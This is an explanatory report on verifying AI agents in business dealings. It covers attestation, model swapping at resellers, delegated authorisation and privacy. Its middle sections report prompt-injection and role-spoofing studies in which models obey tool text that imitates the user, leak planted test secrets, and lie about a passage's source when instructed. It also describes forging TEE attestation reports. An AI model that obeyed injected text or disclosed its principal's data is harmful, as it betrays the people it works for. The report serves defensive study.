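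On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency still urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum methods.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they are also restricting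 access to the research.

The statement names no algorithms, so it does not show whether the weaknesses affect DTLS-SRTP, TLS, MLS or any agent protocol. NIST (2026) issued a statement on what recent research implies for cryptographic security on 3 December, two days before the companies' announcement, so it was not a response to that announcement.

Anthropic had separately published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM (NIST's standard for exchanging keys). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a panel of cryptographers, found that Anthropic's new quantum attack would currently need vastly more computation to break these standards than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The panel expects the attack to improve, however, and advises system designers to make algorithms easy to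 replace. Chapman's draft does not yet allow this, because its naming rule depends on Ed25519.

The panel also recommends the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-DSA, the highest level means signatures of 4,627 bytes instead of 2,420. Companies exchanging a few dozen text messages can easily handle the larger signatures, but Budzyn and colleagues warn that long handshakes are a particular problem for drones and other devices with slow connections.

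## Checking what authentication leaves unproved

Suppose the carrier's agent has passed every check so far. Its certificate is valid, its key belongs to the session, and its signature matches a message that quotes $900 for the delivery. The buyer can then tell which key signed the quote and which company an issuer has linked to that key. The buyer can't tell from these checks which model wrote the message, whether the carrier authorised the price, or whether somebody tricked the agent into quoting it. The message might also trick the buyer's own agent.

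### Which model is answering

An operator can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's keys. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid DID and a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model. The operator may not know the model is compromised, because many agents use a model that another company runs.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for swapped models at "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The study tested 24 endpoints at three resellers and compared their answers with fingerprints, the typical response patterns of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

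These figures cover three popular resellers and are weak evidence about official services. A fingerprint match also makes a model's identity only probable, not certain, and a reseller could pass the test one day and switch models the next. *AEX* (2026) lists other methods, such as statistically comparing an endpoint's answers with those of a reference model, or asking the provider for evidence from inside the model.

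### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation uses hardware to prove which program is running. The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes an attester that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that assesses the evidence, and a relying party that uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. Here the carrier's server would be the attester and the buyer would be the relying party.

The server needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the machine's own operating system is not supposed to be able to read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the steps:

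1. The TEE loads a program and computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The program receives an input, *x*, and produces a response, *r*.
3. The program requests a report from the TEE. The report contains the measurement and Hash(*x*, *r*), and the TEE signs it with a key that the program's operator should not be able to extract.
4. The verifier checks the signature using a certificate from the chip maker or cloud company.
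5. It compares the measurement with one it has computed from the program's public source code, and the second hash with the input and response it has seen.

If everything matches, that exact program produced that response to that input, but the program may still be harmful. Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), so the measurement is useful only if somebody has audited the source code and can rebuild the identical program from it.

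An attacker could also forward a genuine report from someone else's machine. To prevent this, the TEE can include a fresh random number and its own connection key in the report. The buyer's software then checks that the other end of its connection uses the same key, much as a phone checks a certificate fingerprint.

### What a working system could prove

Jin and colleagues built such a system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's TEE. It lets a developer prove, without revealing the rest of the agent, that the agent's answers passed through a guardrail, which is software that screens for unsafe or false content. Verification caught all 210 simulated attacks, though these were repeats of only three kinds: changing the guardrail, the report or the response.

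The TEE took about 98 milliseconds to produce a report, and checking the report took 5. Running the agent and guardrail inside the TEE added between 25% and 38% to their processing time. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, about 18 times as much, mainly because the TEE needed more memory. A company could probably afford this for an agent that negotiates deliveries, but the cost would add up for thousands of small helpers.

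The system did not prove which model answered. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the TEE could at most prove that the program had contacted the genuine service. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails, also ran on an outside service and caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise an agent as safe just because they can prove that a guardrail ran.

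*VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that no existing type of proof is enough for agents that reach their model this way. Attestation would require the model's provider to change the systems that serve it, which is usually impractical for a large service.

An operator that runs its own model has more options. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes attestation for large generative models that covers both the processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions with approved versions before the agent runs. This is close to what the buyer wants to know about the carrier's agent. But the checks have so far run only in simulation, and they produce no signed report that another company could verify.

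Operators may also want to keep their code secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that attestation can prove that a secret program ran, but attestation alone cannot show that the program has a particular safety property. The survey describes a way to attach an audit to the program's hash. The buyer can then rely on the audit without seeing the code, but has to trust the auditor.

### When the operator controls the hardware

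All of this assumes that nobody can extract the key that signs the reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An earlier project's figure for a comparable set-up was around $170,000. With the keys, they could forge reports and pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI software with no TEE protection.

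The attack requires physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that its protections do not cover such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD takes the same position and adds that it plans no fix. That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre run by a company that both sides trust. But if the carrier keeps the server in its own office, the party the buyer wants to check has physical access. Some TEE users now also verify that the hardware is in a known cloud data centre.

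Physical security doesn't always protect attestation keys either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors that extracted the secret used to derive those keys.

### Whether the principal authorised this act

An agent may run the right model and still lack permission to accept a $900 quote. Many agents still act through their user's own login. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that agents use "on-behalf-of" tokens instead. In the process Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent sends the authorisation server its own credential and the user's token, and the server issues a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields. The service can then record which agent acted and for whom.

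An agent may need approval long after its user has logged off. In one existing method, the authorisation server sends a request to the user's phone and issues a token once the user agrees. South doubts this will work at scale, because people who receive thousands of requests will start approving them by reflex. Broad approval in advance avoids the interruptions but gives the agent more power than most tasks need.

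Suppose the buyer's manager forwards some emails to the agent and tells it to get the goods delivered by Friday as cheaply as possible. The agent's token lets it place orders of up to $5,000. The token is valid for both a $900 delivery on Friday and a $400 delivery on Monday, and the service cannot determine which one the manager would have wanted. South contrasts such instructions with a button click, which leaves a clear record of what the user agreed to. An agent has to work out the limits of its authority from text, images or speech.

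The problem gets harder when an agent works for a whole team whose members have different permissions, because no widely used protocol supports shared agents. Otsuka and colleagues also find that a call to an MCP tool carries no verifiable link to the approval that justified it. An investigator may therefore be able to prove that the agent had a valid token but not show why the agent used it.

Someone else may also have persuaded the agent to use it. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker gets it to misuse permissions it legitimately holds. With AI agents, the attacker may only need to write something the agent will read.

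### From a verified message to the model's input

After a phone verifies an SRTP packet, it decrypts the audio and plays it. Bob may believe a lie that Alice tells him, but he won't mistake her words for an instruction from his employer. An AI agent has an extra step that SRTP never had to protect. After the software verifies a message, it puts the text into the model's context, the single sequence of text that the model reads before it responds. The context also contains the operator's instructions, the user's requests and tool results.

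Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software separates messages with special tokens that no sender can type, and it usually puts a label such as "user" or "tool" right after the separator. But the label is an ordinary token, and the same word can appear anywhere in a message. A name such as "the carrier" would normally be ordinary text too. The model has to learn from training which of these labels to rely on, and it doesn't check a signature when it reads them.

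Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested whether text from a tool could pass for a request from the user. The October study used two test beds. The first was AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful. Because models refuse or fail some of these tasks even when the user asks, the researchers measured how often each model carried them out in both situations:

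| Model | When the user asked | When a tool result imitated the user | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |

Four of the six models obeyed the impostor almost as often as they obeyed the user. Opus 5's result above 100% is within the margin of error.

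The second test bed used simpler tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating controls. The attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so a model had less reason to refuse them as harmful. The attack succeeded 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 98.5% of the time against the other five models.

Edelman and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage by letting it insert any text into a tool's result unaltered. When they restored AgentDojo's standard formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. With another common format, it worked on both. Careful formatting can therefore help, but an operator cannot rely on it.

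### What the countermeasures achieved

The models relied on two misleading clues: whether a passage was written like a user's message, and whether its layout resembled the start of a new message. The correct rule is to trust only the special tokens, and the researchers proved that even a tiny two-layer network could follow it. Ordinary training does little to teach models this rule, because the style, layout and special tokens all match in normal conversations.

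They then trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist one kind of imitation at a time. The table shows how often it correctly identified the source of a passage, using imitations that it had not seen in training:

| Type of conversation | Before training | After training against imitated style | After training against imitated layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitated style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
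| Imitated layout, in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitated layout, in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. A company that tested its model only on the attacks it had trained against could wrongly conclude it had solved the problem.

A detector that compares each passage's actual source with the source the model attributes it to did better. The software always has the actual source, so only the model's attribution has to be estimated. Edelman and colleagues estimated it with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the detector caught more than 99% of the imitations with no false alarms. Asking the model directly caught every attack at first, but after the attacker added an instruction to lie about the source, it caught none with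 Gemma and a quarter with Qwen.

The researchers did not test the detector on the closed models in the first table, so those models have no "after" figures. The buyer could not add the detector to a closed model, because running it requires access to the model's internal activity. The detector also misses attacks that do not imitate another role, such as when the carrier's agent, writing openly as the carrier, persuades the buyer's agent to accept a bad price.

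The study did not test signed messages between agents, but signing them would not remove the weakness. If the carrier's agent sent text that imitated the buyer's manager, the signature would correctly identify the carrier, but the buyer's model could still treat the text as the manager's request. The signature would help the buyer prove afterwards who sent the text.

### Names, job titles and 40 test secrets

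A familiar name may even make a model less careful. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces where an attacker had planted misleading text in emails, web pages or instruction files. Across 120 scenarios, the attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the five models, and in 75% against GPT-5.1. Newer models have since replaced both.

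In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested eight cases in which an attacker tried to make Sonnet 4.6 leak information about a company's computer systems. Each case contained five test secrets. When the workplace files identified colleagues by name, and those names matched the senders of the planted emails, the agent leaked all 40 secrets. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the rest of the attack unchanged, it leaked 19.

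Wei and colleagues believe that the agent trusted an email more when the sender's name matched a colleague it knew about. This is plausible, but the sample is effectively eight cases rather than 40 secrets, because an agent that leaks one secret is likely to leak the others in the same file. At least five of the eight cases must have improved, since 21 secrets stayed private and no case had more than five. If names made no difference, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and eight would happen about 0.8% of the time. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence of some effect in these cases, but little idea of its size.

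Sonnet 4.6 leaked information in 65% of such attacks across the whole benchmark, so leaking in all eight cases is unusually bad. If the researchers chose cases in which the attack had already worked, some of the improvement could have appeared in any second run. The test also covered only one model and one type of workplace, so it doesn't show whether other agents would behave the same way.

The experiment also did not involve verified identities. The agent compared one piece of text with another. Real authentication could have exposed an outsider who used a colleague's name, but not an attacker who had taken over the colleague's account. If models do give familiar names too much weight, a "verified" label could make the attacker with the stolen account more persuasive, but the experiment did not test this.

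### What identity is worth

Critics think that work on agent identity addresses the wrong problem. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the web's new identity layer will show who is making a request but not whether to allow it. Flanagan, who works on identity standards, likewise writes that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A service may not need to know the principal either, as long as the agent can prove that it has permission.

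Defenders reply that a service can't apply its access rules until it knows who they apply to. South adds that operators need identity to cancel a stolen credential and to keep a useful record of what each agent did. Flanagan suggests liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent overspends or buys something its user had forbidden, somebody has to work out who gave it what authority and who should pay.

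The evidence so far supports the critics' narrower point. Signing phone calls made numbers harder to fake without clearly reducing fraud, and the role-spoofing attacks would work even if every message had a valid signature. But a lasting identity check would have stopped the impostor who took over the agent Ash by changing a display name. A system that cannot identify its participants has no defence against attacks like this one, which depend on a false identity.

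Accountability also depends on how easily an agent can get a new identity. A supplier can block a dishonest agent's key, but the agent's operator can create another in seconds. South sees a similar weakness in MCP's registration method, which let any software sign itself up and so produced many anonymous clients. Blocking works much better when the key can be traced to a company that would lose business if blocked.

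### The privacy cost

That link to a principal can expose their private life. Flanagan gives examples of people who use an agent because of a disability, to find affordable housing, or to look for new work without their current clients finding out. Websites already track what people visit. An agent's requests may also reveal what a person is trying to do, what limits they have set, and which decisions they are willing to leave to software.

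Accountability tools add to this risk. An on-behalf-of token improves the record by naming the user, but it can also let services combine what they know about that user, as can an identifier that an agent reuses everywhere. Companies face a similar problem, because a carrier that can link all of a buyer's requests may learn how urgently the buyer needs a delivery.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a partial remedy, zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential's data. A well-designed proof also prevents services from linking separate uses of the credential. The carrier could then confirm that an agent may spend $900 without learning who its principal is. But if the payment later failed, the carrier would need another way to find out whom to pursue.
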